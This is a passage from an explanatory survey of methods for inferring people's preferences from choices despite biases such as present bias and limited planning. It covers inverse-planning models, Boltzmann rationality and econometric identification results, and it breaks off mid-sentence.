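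The new rule still fitted much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 (lower is better). Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not, and found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies brought the score down to 71.7. The researchers could then see how much weight people gave to the better experts, which they could not have learnt from Centaur alone. They did not have to infer what the participants wanted, because the experiment had asked participants to choose the better product.

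## Naming the possible mistakes in advance

Shah and colleagues' flexible planner network needed thousands of grids, and they concluded that a program would also need some knowledge of specific human biases. One way to supply that knowledge is to list a few mistakes people might be making and have the program infer the strength of each one together with what the person wants. With only a few unknowns, the program can work from a handful of choices, but somebody has to think of the right mistakes beforehand.

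### Alice and the doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) listed two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and simulated people looking for somewhere to eat. One of them, Alice, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but on the way she comes to a doughnut shop and eats there instead.

Alice has chosen badly whichever food she prefers. If she wanted doughnuts, she should have gone to the branch of the doughnut shop closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. A naive discounter makes this mistake. Beth, who has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

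Evans and colleagues describe each person by five unknowns:

- the reward from each restaurant, part of it on arrival and part of it one step later
- what the person believes about which restaurants are open
- whether the person discounts the future at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated
- how steeply the person discounts, k
- how reliably the person picks the better option, α, which plays the same part as β in the Boltzmann formula

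The value of an action a in state s, seen from d steps beforehand, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k·d) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(α·EU), with d set to zero for the choice they are making now. The two kinds of discounter differ only in how they predict a′. The naive one expects to choose at delay d + 1, as if today's view of the options would last. The sophisticated one resets the delay to zero, which is how they will really choose when the time comes.

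The learner then applies Bayes' rule. Each unknown starts with a uniform prior, so every value within a fixed range is equally likely. The learner tries every combination of values on a grid and gives more weight to those that better predict the observed choices. For Alice, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in to the doughnuts.

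Every agent on this list pursues reward, even if imperfectly. The list leaves out the negated and indifferent planners, which gives them a prior probability of zero. Evans and colleagues excluded these planners by assumption because behaviour could not have ruled them out.

### Temptation or taste

In another example from Evans and colleagues, the same person eats doughnuts at two of three lunches and takes the long way round to the café at the other. A learner whose list of possible mistakes leaves out time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner, which includes it, puts the probability that the person prefers the café at 0.59.

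A two-hypothesis version with invented figures shows how one detour can outweigh two visits to the doughnut shop. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the person prefers the café but is easily tempted, or that they prefer doughnuts. On the first two days, every route to the café passes the shop. On the third, there is also a longer route that avoids it.

| What the person does | Probability if tempted | Probability if they prefer doughnuts |
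|---|---|---|
| Day 1: eats doughnuts | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Day 2: eats doughnuts | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Day 3: takes the long way to the café | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.256 | 0.0405 |

After two days, the probability of temptation is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.81), or 44%. After the detour, it is 0.256 / (0.256 + 0.0405), or 86%. Doughnut lunches are weak evidence because they are likely under both hypotheses, but someone who prefers doughnuts would take the detour only by accident.

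This inference depends on accidents being rare. If someone who prefers doughnuts slips one time in five, the probabilities in the last column become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the final answer falls from 86% to 67%. Evans and colleagues found the same effect in their model, where the 0.59 rose as they made high noise less likely in the prior.

The inference also depends on which explanations the list leaves out. A person who loves doughnuts but wants a long walk and a salad every third day would behave in the same way. If that explanation predicts the three lunches as well as temptation does, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the two unchanged from the prior. Evans and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each restaurant has the same reward at every lunch. Observing more lunches could test the every-third-day explanation, but another reward function could always be written to fit those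 too.

The model also makes the normative assumption that the undiscounted reward represents what Alice wants. Someone who thinks Alice knows best when she is hungry and standing at the shop door could accept every prediction of the model and still conclude that the detour was the mistake. Economists have separately studied whether records of choices can determine the strength of such a present bias.

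### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues had no true answer to compare with, so they asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café, then rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

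Without the earlier lunches, people thought of temptation less often. When 31 people explained Alice's route in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, they more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing about the closer shop, or an ordinary preference. The model's top three explanations were the same as people's. It scored temptation lower because temptation explains these routes only if the rewards lie within a narrow range.

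A third group of 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% inferred a preference for the café, close to the model's 0.59. But that is 27 people against 23, a split that could easily happen by chance. The result does show that many people don't simply count visits, since a count would favour doughnuts.

Agreement with human judges is a limited test. It can show that the program shares people's assumptions about temptation, but those assumptions could be wrong about Alice. Evans and colleagues wrote that finding another standard was a priority for later work.

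In slides for a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues applied the method to a case closer to the student's late paper. Someone promises to comment on a friend's draft, then puts it off for a week. Doing the work lowers the commenter's utility by 1 once, then raises it by R each day until the friend submits the paper.

Suppose R is 0.5, k is 1 and there are six days of benefit left. Ignoring discounting, doing the work today is worth 6 × 0.5 − 1 = 2. To a naive discounter, doing it today looks worth about −0.20 and doing it tomorrow about 0.05, so they wait. The next day, less benefit is left, and even doing the work a day later no longer looks worthwhile. An optimal planner would have done the work for any R above about 0.17, so a learner that assumes optimal planning infers that the person hardly cares about the friend and made the promise by accident. Evans and colleagues' learner, which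 allows for discounting, gave a higher but still low estimate of R.

### Limits on thinking and attention

People also make mistakes because they stop thinking too soon. Jacob and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one but settles for the blue one when the route to the orange one becomes harder to work out, even though it is no longer than before. A Boltzmann model cannot explain the switch, because its probabilities depend only on how good each action is, and that has not changed.

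Their model adds an *inference budget*, b, which is the number of steps of computation that the person spends on a decision. The learner doesn't know b, so it averages over the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) · P(a | s, R, b), with the sum running over every budget b

It then looks for the reward function R and the distribution of budgets that best fit the behaviour. A single run of the search gives the predictions for every smaller budget as well, because a search that looks 20 moves ahead has already looked one move ahead, then two, and so on. This saves the program from planning again for every budget, which would be slow.

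Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead, and the model had to infer both these limits and the reward at each exit. It predicted 44% of moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered the limits almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues therefore attribute its remaining errors to the inferred rewards. Some of those errors may only reflect the agents' random choices. But if this explanation is right, the model inferred the limits better than the rewards, even though the agents behaved exactly as it assumed.

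The gains were much smaller with people. In a game where a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, with separate budgets fitted for players of different skill. The figure was 83.9% for a Boltzmann model and 83.3% for a model based on the literal meaning of each description. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for a model that adjusted a different setting of the search.

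The inferred budgets made sense, since they rose with the time allowed per chess move and with the players' skill. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every chess player wanted to win, so the chess results don't show that the method can separate an unknown goal from a limit on thinking.

Attention is limited too. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan with only some of the objects on the road in mind. Keeping an object in mind takes effort, so drivers tend to attend to objects that affect the plan. Habit also affects what they attend to, so someone who learnt to drive in southern California may ignore ice.

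Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, gave the learner the drivers' goals, and had it infer three such habits from 125 trips by each driver. It estimated a habit of ignoring traffic cones more accurately than a habit of ignoring parked cars. A driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone, but loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Drivers therefore tend to notice a parked car in their way whatever their habits, so a habit of ignoring parked cars rarely affects what they do. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, but again with simulated drivers.

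*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) estimates both a decision-maker's rewards and the disutility of gathering information. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) infers the limits on a person's planning. It also chooses the tasks expected to reveal those limits best, which a learner that only observes behaviour cannot do.

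### One number for every mistake

The shortest possible list has one item, the β of the Boltzmann formula. Researchers often set β to 1 or another convenient value. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated it instead. They gave each simulated person four known reward functions, collected five demonstrations for each, and chose the β that made the demonstrations most likely. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five more demonstrations. Like Algorithm 1 of Shah and colleagues, the method needs tasks with known rewards, but very few of them.

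Each simulated person had one of three biases. Fitting β gave better results than β = 1 for myopic people and for people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It made no difference for optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best β for a myopic person was about the same across reward functions, so a value learnt in one task was useful in the next, but for optimists it varied. A learner given the exact bias often did much better than one with a fitted β.

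Part of the benefit comes from avoiding overconfidence. Suppose a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by g. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of this choice, under the person's true reward function, is at most exp(−β·g). With g = 1, this bound is 0.37 for β = 1 but only 0.007 for β = 5, so a learner that sets β too high can almost rule out the true reward function after one mistake. Setting β too low does less damage, and they advise erring on that side.

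A single number, β, can't describe the mistake behind the student's late papers. Suppose the learner is told that starting now is worth 1 more to the student than waiting, and observes the student waiting nine times out of ten. No positive β fits that pattern, so the best fit is β = 0, which treats start dates as coin tosses. The learner no longer infers that the student likes starting late, but it can't use the pattern to learn what the student does want, as it could with a model of the planning fallacy.

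Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who steered through grids with deliberately awkward controls. Fitting β improved the inferences from their demonstrations. It didn't help when people only had to choose the better of two routes, which they did almost perfectly. The study was small, and awkward controls are more likely to cause slips than systematic biases.

### When a biased person reveals more

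Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational one. They had expected biases to make goals harder to infer, even for a learner that knew the bias exactly.

One example is a driver who has to merge into another lane. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two cars, however much they care about speed. A driver who plans only a short way ahead does the same if they care little about speed, but tries to overtake by leaving the road if they care a lot. An observer can therefore learn how much the driver cares about speed only from the behaviour of the one who plans a short way ahead.

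The amount that behaviour can reveal is the *mutual information* between the reward function and the policy:

I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

H measures the learner's uncertainty about the reward function before and after it sees the policy. The difference is large when different rewards lead to different behaviour. An optimal planner often produces the same policy for many reward functions, while some biased planners produce a different policy for each. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while a suitably irrational person's behaviour reveals it completely.

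In the merging task there were four possible reward functions. If they are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is ln 4, or about 1.386.

| How many steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

One would expect these figures if the most short-sighted driver overtook under two of the four reward functions, the driver planning five steps ahead under one, and the driver planning seven steps ahead under none.

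Chan and colleagues found similar effects in small random tasks. At its best strength, every bias they tried was more informative than rationality, except one based on prospect theory. Extreme strengths often made inference worse. The comparison somewhat favours the biases, because it uses the best strength of each.

The benefit depends on having the right model. When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. But in many cases, a learner that modelled the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This supports listing possible biases without fixing their strengths, provided the true bias is on the list.

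The gains over rational behaviour come from cases where the learner knew the planner exactly, so they show how much a good model of the planner helps but not how to get one.

### Mistakes that fade with practice

A learner can avoid listing mistakes if it assumes that they eventually go away. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this in two ways. In the simplest case, a person repeatedly chooses among the same options, like someone finding out which films they enjoy. The person has *no regret* if

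max Σ R(a*) − Σ R(aₜ) ≤ f(T)

where both sums run over T choices, a* is the best single option, aₜ is what the person chose at time t, and f(T) grows more slowly than T. If f(T) is √T, for instance, the average loss is at most 0.1 per choice after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. The person can make any mistakes at all along the way.

This is enough to find out what is best for the person. At each step, the learner assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person chose last and 0 to everything else. Acting on these rewards means copying the person one step late, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss is at most 1 + f(T). In tasks with several states, the learner copies the person's last choice in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

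But the assumption isn't enough to recover the rewards themselves. Suppose someone always watches thrillers. They have no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy all films equally. Any estimate of the rewards will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average error shrinks.

The other definition requires the person to choose Boltzmann-rationally according to their current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate to approach the truth. The person sometimes picks worse options, so the learner can count the choices and invert the Boltzmann formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person's total error grows like √T, the learner's grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks towards zero.

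This requires the learner to know β and some fixed total for the rewards. The guarantee holds only once the person has tried every option, and it is weaker when they rarely choose some of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether a learner can also guarantee good predictions of the person's eventual choice probabilities.

The no-regret result requires little of the person, but the learner gains very little from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that copying the person's last choice does not explain it, and that the copied choice may be useless in a new environment. They also point out that their Boltzmann learner must eventually reach perfect estimates, which people with limited capacities may never do.

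## Present bias in records of choices: what economists have proved

Evans and colleagues' learner could put a probability on temptation because it started from a short list of explanations, each with a prior. Economists have asked whether a researcher who has no priors, but knows exactly how often people choose each option in every situation, could work out how strongly they favour the present. The answer depends on what the researcher assumes about rewards and about the random part of people's choices.

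### Two discount factors

Present bias is extra weight on whatever happens now, beyond steady discounting of the future. Economists usually describe it with two numbers. At time t, a person values a stream of rewards as

Uₜ = uₜ + β·(δ·uₜ₊₁ + δ²·uₜ₊₂ + δ³·uₜ₊₃ + …)

The standard discount factor δ applies once for every step of delay. The present-bias factor β applies just once to anything in the future, however long the delay. If β is 1, the person discounts steadily, and if β is below 1, they are present-biased. (This β is different from the β in the Boltzmann formula, which economists fix at 1.) The model is called quasi-hyperbolic discounting because it approximates hyperbolic discounting.

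A person with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 who is offered 10 today or 15 tomorrow compares 10 with 0.6 × 15 = 9 and takes the 10. If both rewards are a month further away, they compare 0.6 × 10 = 6 with 9 and prefer the 15. Hyperbolic discounters reverse their preferences in the same way.

An unbiased person could make the same two choices if the value of the rewards to them depended on the date. For example, they might expect to be too full tomorrow to enjoy the larger reward, so that it is worth only 9 to them, but expect to be hungry every day a month from now. They would then take the 10 today and prefer the 15 next month without discounting anything.

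This explanation would not hold if the person planned to wait for the 15, learnt nothing new during the month, and then took the 10 when the day came. But a record of choices normally contains only what the person did on the day, not the plan. To find present bias in such a record, a researcher must assume that at least some rewards stay the same while something else changes.

### Any discount factors fit

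The student with the late paper can show how little the choices settle. Each evening, the student writes or rests. Let the reward for resting be 0, and suppose that an evening of writing improves the student's prospects in the next period by 10. If the student's choices follow the Boltzmann formula, then

ln( P(write) / P(rest) ) = r + βδ × 10

where r is the immediate reward for writing. The student writes on half of all evenings, so the left side is 0. Two explanations, with invented figures, are:

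| Explanation | r | Writes if it adds 10 | Writes if it adds 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting (β = 1, δ = 1) | −10 | 50% | 88% |
| Present bias (β = 0.6, δ = 1) | −6 | 50% | 77% |

The unbiased student hates writing so much that an evening of it has no net value to them, so a helper has no reason to interfere. The present-biased student would gain 4 from each evening of writing, by their own long-run standards, but still skips half of them. The evenings observed so far don't distinguish the two students.

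John Rust proved in 1994 that choices do not determine the discount factor in models of this kind, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 how much the choices leave undetermined. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) extends the result to present bias. Once the reward for one reference action, such as resting, is fixed in every state, exactly one reward function reproduces all the choice probabilities for each β and δ.

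The proof works backwards from the last period. That period has no future, so the log odds of each action relative to the reference action equal the difference between their rewards. In the period before, the researcher picks any β and δ, calculates how much the discounted future contributes to the log odds, and treats the rest as the present reward. The same step works for every earlier period, so no set of choice probabilities can rule out any pair of discount factors.

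Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion, but they allowed every conceivable planner. Here the researcher assumes that the person knows the true transition probabilities, chooses with a known kind of randomness and foresees their own future choices. Only two numbers describing the planner are unknown, yet for every value of those numbers, some reward function fits the choices perfectly.

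The last column of the table matters to economists because they estimate such models largely to predict how people would respond to something new. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it. Researchers used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then used the estimates to predict the effects of a lower tax. Two explanations that fit past behaviour equally well can give different predictions of such effects.

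Fixing the reward for resting at 0 is also an assumption. Abbring and colleagues point out that choice data cannot reject it, and that it affects the model's predictions about many, but not all, interventions.

### Variables that change only the future

The table also suggests a way out. Suppose that some papers really do add 12 to the student's prospects while others add 10, and that an evening of writing is equally tiresome for both. If the student writes on 77% of evenings for the more valuable papers and 50% for the others, the log odds differ by 1.2. The present reward is the same in both cases, so the whole difference must come from the future:

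1.2 = βδ × (12 − 10)

This gives βδ = 0.6, so r = −6. The calculation depends on an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some observed variable changes future prospects but not the present reward.

Abbring and colleagues find natural exclusion restrictions in a model of households buying margarine. A household's pleasure from buying one brand this week depends on that brand's price and on which brand the household is used to, but not on the prices of the other three brands. Those prices still matter to a household that thinks ahead, because they help to predict next week's prices and buying a brand today makes the household used to it. So if rival prices affect a household's choice between this brand and some other spread, the household must be thinking about the future.

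Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor*, had already shown that for people without present bias, exclusion restrictions usually narrow δ to a finite set of values. The restrictions also make the model testable, because there may be no discount factor that satisfies all the resulting equations, whereas some reward function always fits if no restrictions are imposed.

The student's two kinds of paper are not enough to identify present bias, because they reveal only the product βδ = 0.6. The student could be present-biased, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1, or steadily impatient, with β = 1 and δ = 0.6. The two cases differ in how the student weighs two future dates. Today, the present-biased student cares equally about tomorrow and the day after, while the impatient one cares less about the day after.

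The researcher therefore needs at least three periods. With an exclusion restriction in the second period, Abbring and colleagues recover βδ as above. Another in the first period gives an equation of the form

D = βδ·A + βδ²·B + (βδ)²·C

D is the difference in log odds between two states with the same present reward. The researcher can calculate A, B and C from later choices and the transition probabilities. A measures how far today's choice affects prospects in the next period, and B measures how far that effect lasts into the period after. Since βδ is already known, the only unknown is the extra δ in the middle term. Solving the equation gives δ, and dividing βδ by δ gives β.

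With more periods, each exclusion restriction still produces a polynomial equation in β and δ whose coefficients come from the data. Each equation describes a curve on a graph of β against δ, and the candidate discount factors are the points where the curves cross. If one restriction applies m periods before the end of the task and another applies n periods before, Bézout's theorem implies that their curves cross at most m × n times. For tasks with no end, the limit is the square of the number of states. The margarine model has 120 states, so two restrictions could in principle leave up to 14,400 candidates, but it has 3,400 usable restrictions to narrow them down.

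The theorem has an exception for curves that share a whole section. This happens if both restrictions apply in the second-to-last period, because β and δ then appear in each equation only as the product βδ, so infinitely many pairs satisfy both equations.

The method also requires people to be sophisticated, because the researcher uses their later choices to calculate what they expected from the future. That calculation is wrong for naive people.

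### A precise product and imprecise parts

Abbring and colleagues tested the three-period case on simulated people with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Given the exact choice probabilities, the method recovered both numbers. They then estimated β and δ from each of 100 data sets of a million simulated people. The estimates were spread along the curve βδ = 0.4, so the product was estimated fairly precisely, but β and δ separately were not. When they assumed no present bias, they estimated δ at 0.40 from the same kind of data, so a researcher who made that assumption would have concluded that these people were simply very impatient.

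Two of the three terms in the equation for D depend on β and δ only through their product, so only the middle term can help separate them. That term is small if the effects of today's choice fade quickly, which makes β and δ hard to separate. With invented values of A = 1, B = 0.1 and C = 0.1 and a known product of 0.6, D is 0.696 for the present-biased student (β = 0.6) and 0.672 for the impatient one (β = 1). Near a 50–50 choice, this difference of 0.024 in log odds is about 0.6 of a percentage point. The researcher would have to measure choice probabilities more precisely than that to tell whether the student is biased at all.

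Abbring and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the kind of evidence that exclusion restrictions supply. The defining sign of present bias is a reversal, like the switch between the 10 and the 15. Exclusion restrictions contain information about reversals, since a δ that fits one equation will fail in the other if the person is present-biased. But each equation compares long sequences of expected choices, which makes the reversal hard to detect. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead at whether people pay to restrict their own future choices, for instance by locking up savings.

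They also report that the margarine data gave imprecise estimates of β and δ, but those estimates are not public. Daljord died in June 2020, and when Abbring and Iskhakov posted the paper in July 2025, they left the results out because they no longer had access to the proprietary data. In the version without present bias, the estimate of δ was 0.41 per week, which would mean that a household values a saving two weeks away at about a sixth of the same saving today. Such impatience is hard to believe, so the model's assumptions may be wrong.

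### Rewards that stay the same over time

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves a stronger result for sophisticated people. In tasks with a fixed end, the choice probabilities determine a single value of β and a single value of δ, and Tsubota gives a formula for both. The main difference is that Tsubota assumes all rewards stay the same over time, while Abbring and colleagues let every reward change from one period to the next and hold only a few selected ones equal.

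Under that assumption, time works like an exclusion restriction. If the student is in the same situation five weeks and four weeks before the end of term, writing is equally tiresome on both dates. Any change in how often the student writes must come from having less time left. Each extra period adds another such comparison, so a long enough record determines both discount factors.

Tsubota's method needs eight periods of data when the situation can take three values. It needs only four if the data include another variable with three values that changes independently of what the person does. Tsubota reports that the estimates were good in simulations. But estimates can be imprecise even when the formula has only one solution, and the simulations kept the rewards constant. A real student may find writing harder at the end of term, when other deadlines pile up. The researcher would then attribute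 the effects of growing tiredness to the student's patience.

*Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting Using a Terminating Action* (Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao, 2023) also assumes constant rewards, and studies tasks that a person can end for good, such as by dropping out of school or installing solar panels. The person makes no further choices after such an action, which simplifies the comparison between acting now and acting later. If the researcher observes the last three periods, the method works for both naive and sophisticated people. For sophisticated people, any four consecutive periods are enough. The method also removes the need to fix the reward for a reference action.

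*Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Schiraldi and Levy, 2020) uses tasks in which earlier choices change which options are available later. Their method can separate β from δ only if people can make delayed commitments, which bind them today to something that takes effect several periods later. People who know they are present-biased may want to bind their future selves while keeping tomorrow free. Schiraldi and Levy also show why field experiments that offer one commitment on one occasion, as they typically do, provide too little information to measure both factors.

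### Tasks with a deadline

All the methods so far assume that the researcher knows the shape of the random part of choices, usually the shape that produces the Boltzmann formula. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) show that, for one common kind of task, nothing can be learnt about present bias without assuming that the shape is known.

In their model, a person has T days to complete a one-time task, such as paying a parking fine, and suffers a penalty if they miss the deadline. The payoff from doing the task, which can be positive or negative, is drawn independently each day from the same distribution. The person sees today's payoff but not tomorrow's, and does the task if today's payoff is higher than the value they place on waiting.

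Even perfectly patient people in this model have a good reason to wait, because acting may be easier tomorrow. This reason weakens as fewer days remain. Heidhues and Strack prove that anyone with β–δ discounting, present-biased or not, is at least as likely to act on each day as on the day before, given that they have not yet acted. A rush before the deadline is therefore not evidence of present bias. Some earlier research had treated it as evidence, for example by classifying people who chose a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators.

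They then prove the converse. For any list of daily completion probabilities that lie strictly between 0 and 1 and never fall from one day to the next, and any β above 0 and up to 1, some distribution of payoffs produces exactly those probabilities. If the person is sophisticated, this holds for any δ above 0 and up to 1 and any penalty. If the person is fully naive, it holds as long as δ is below 1 and the penalty is a real loss. A researcher can therefore learn nothing about β, δ, or whether the person is naive or sophisticated from completion times alone, even when the researcher knows exactly how likely the person is to act on each day. Already knowing δ would not help the researcher learn β or whether the person is naive.

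Suppose somebody must do a chore today or tomorrow, and each day it takes either 1.5 or 2.5 units of effort, with equal chances. A patient person expects it to take 2 units tomorrow, so they do it today if it takes 1.5 and wait if it takes 2.5. A person with β = 0.6 feels tomorrow's expected effort as only 1.2 units, so they wait in both cases. But if the chore takes 1 or 3 units instead, this person does it today when it takes 1. They then finish on the first day half the time, just as the patient person does when the chore takes 1.5 or 2.5. The greater variation in effort exactly offsets the present bias, even though the average effort is 2 units in both cases.

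Knowing the mean and variance of the payoffs does not, in general, help to detect present bias. Heidhues and Strack show that if the task is compulsory or the researcher can't observe the penalty, a perfectly patient and unbiased person could produce any rising list of probabilities, whatever the mean and variance (provided the variance isn't zero). Detecting bias would require knowing finer features of the payoff distribution, such as whether it is symmetric, which researchers rarely know.

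Most applied researchers assume a standard payoff distribution and then estimate β. Heidhues and Strack tested this approach on a simulated person with no present bias, five days to act and payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution. They gave the analyst the exact completion probabilities, the true mean and spread of the payoffs, and the true δ of 1, but not the shape of the distribution.

| Shape the analyst assumes | Estimated β (true value 1) |
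|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63–0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56–0.57 |

The wrong shapes also fitted the data extremely well. The log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, was −1.59186 for the correct shape and −1.59187 for the normal one. An analyst who tried only the four wrong shapes and kept the best would have reported that the person was naive, with a β of about 0.82. More data does not always help either. In a variant where the person was naive with a β of 0.9, the estimates moved further from the truth as the number of days grew.

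With two options, the Boltzmann formula implies the logistic shape. For most purposes, the formula is a convenient description of noise, and small errors in it do little harm. In a deadline task, however, the formula alone determines how biased the person appears to be.

Wang and colleagues regard this result as complementary to theirs, because they study models in which the distribution is known. That is fair, and their data are also richer, because situations differ in ways the researcher can see. But the methods of Abbring and colleagues and of Tsubota also start from a known distribution, and it isn't clear how much their success depends on that assumption. Heidhues and Strack ask in which other settings the conclusions come from the assumed shape of the distribution.

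### What would bring present bias back into view

Heidhues and Strack warn that their negative result does not mean present bias can never be measured. The result also does not establish how common procrastination is, since present bias may still be the main reason many people finish at the last minute.

They prove that a researcher can recover some information about present bias by also knowing what continuing with the task is worth to the person on each day. For a tax return, the researcher could ask how much the person would pay to have somebody else file it immediately. If the person is patient and is waiting for an easy day, the value of waiting should drop quickly near the deadline, because few chances remain. If the person is present-biased, part of the appeal of waiting is avoiding the effort today, and that part doesn't shrink as the deadline approaches.

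For sophisticated people whose utility is linear in money, this reasoning gives a set of inequalities that β and δ must satisfy. Estimating β precisely this way takes a lot of data. For the unbiased person in the table, five days of answers are consistent with any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even when the researcher knows that δ is 1. Twenty days of answers determine β closely if the researcher knows δ, but a β of 0.84 still fits if the researcher doesn't.

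A learner that only observes behaviour would not have these answers, but it might observe people making commitments. Within the β–δ model, anyone who pays to remove one of their own future options must be time-inconsistent. But people who don't commit may also be time-inconsistent. In Heidhues and Strack's model, nobody wants an earlier deadline, not even a sophisticated person with a strong present bias, because it would mean fewer chances of an easy day. Naive people don't see any need for commitment.

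The researcher could instead assume more. Heidhues and Strack note, from earlier work on tax filing, that completion times determine β if the person is naive and the researcher knows δ and the shape and variance of the payoffs. The table shows what happens if the assumed shape is wrong.

Pooling data from different people causes a separate problem. Suppose a third of a group pays a fine on the first of three days and everybody else waits until the last. Of those who still have to pay, 33% pay on the first day, none on the second and all on the third. No individual discounter in the model could produce a rate that falls and then rises, so a researcher who treated the group as one person would reject the model for the wrong reason.

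### Mammograms and bed nets

Economists were estimating present bias from real decisions before most of these proofs existed. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2015) studied women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. A scan is unpleasant now and may bring benefits later, so a woman who puts it off might be present-biased, or she might dislike the scan or expect little benefit from it. They also wanted to measure naivety, which added a third unknown, the present-bias factor that a woman expects her future self to have. They relied on exclusion restrictions. Family history, for example, could provide one if it changed what a woman stood to gain from screening but not how unpleasant the scan was.

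Fang and Wang (2015) claimed to prove that enough exclusion restrictions determine all the unknowns for "almost all data sets" that the model can generate. Other researchers often cited the result, but Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* that the claim is empty.

The fault lies in the meaning of "almost all". Fang and Wang use it to mean every data set except a collection with zero volume in the space of all conceivable data sets, much as a line has zero area in a plane. But their model has more equations than unknowns, so it can produce only very special data. If a technical condition in the proof holds, the data sets that the model can produce also have zero volume, so the exception covers every case that the claim was supposed to be about. Fang and Wang had not checked the condition, and if it fails,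 their proof does not work.

Abbring and Daljord give the example of a model that has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and predicts that three measurements will each equal a₁ + a₂. The model can produce only data in which all three measurements agree, and such data have zero volume among all possible triples, so the model is identified for almost all data sets by Fang and Wang's definition. Yet no data set it can produce determines a₁ and a₂ separately. If the measurements are all 7, the unknowns could be 3 and 4, or 1 and 6.

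The comment does not prove that the mammography estimates are wrong, or even that the model is unidentified. Abbring and colleagues think their own results may turn out to support the model. But their method does not cover people who are partly naive, and Abbring and Daljord describe that case as open. Tsubota is more pessimistic and assumes sophistication, arguing that naivety depends on what people expect themselves to do and that choices do not reveal this. Until someone settles the question, readers cannot tell how far the mammography study's conclusions about naivety come from women's choices and how far from the form of the model.

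Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi collected other data as well as choices to account for naivety. Their study, as Wang and colleagues describe it, examined the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets in rural India. A household pays for a net now and gains protection from malaria later. The researchers allowed for three types of people (time-consistent, naive and sophisticated) and estimated each type's share of the population, along with their discount factors.

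For this they needed observations of the final period and specially collected data on differences in people's beliefs. Their exclusion restriction was the assumption that a household's beliefs affect what it expects from the future but not its present reward. Suppose two households face the same price and have the same income, but one expects more malaria. If that household is much keener to buy a net, it must care a good deal about the future. If both are equally reluctant to buy one, they probably give the future little weight.

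The assumption is plausible for the money spent on a net, but less so for the other effects of owning one. Someone who worries about malaria may sleep better under a net tonight, which is a present reward. A researcher who ruled out this reward would count some of that relief as patience.

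## Wrong beliefs or different wishes

The bed-net study needed separate data on what households believed about malaria. A learner that only observes behaviour has no such data, yet some biases consist entirely of false beliefs about what actions lead to. The student with the late paper may plan perfectly well, but on the false belief that the writing will take two weeks. Such a person's planner is

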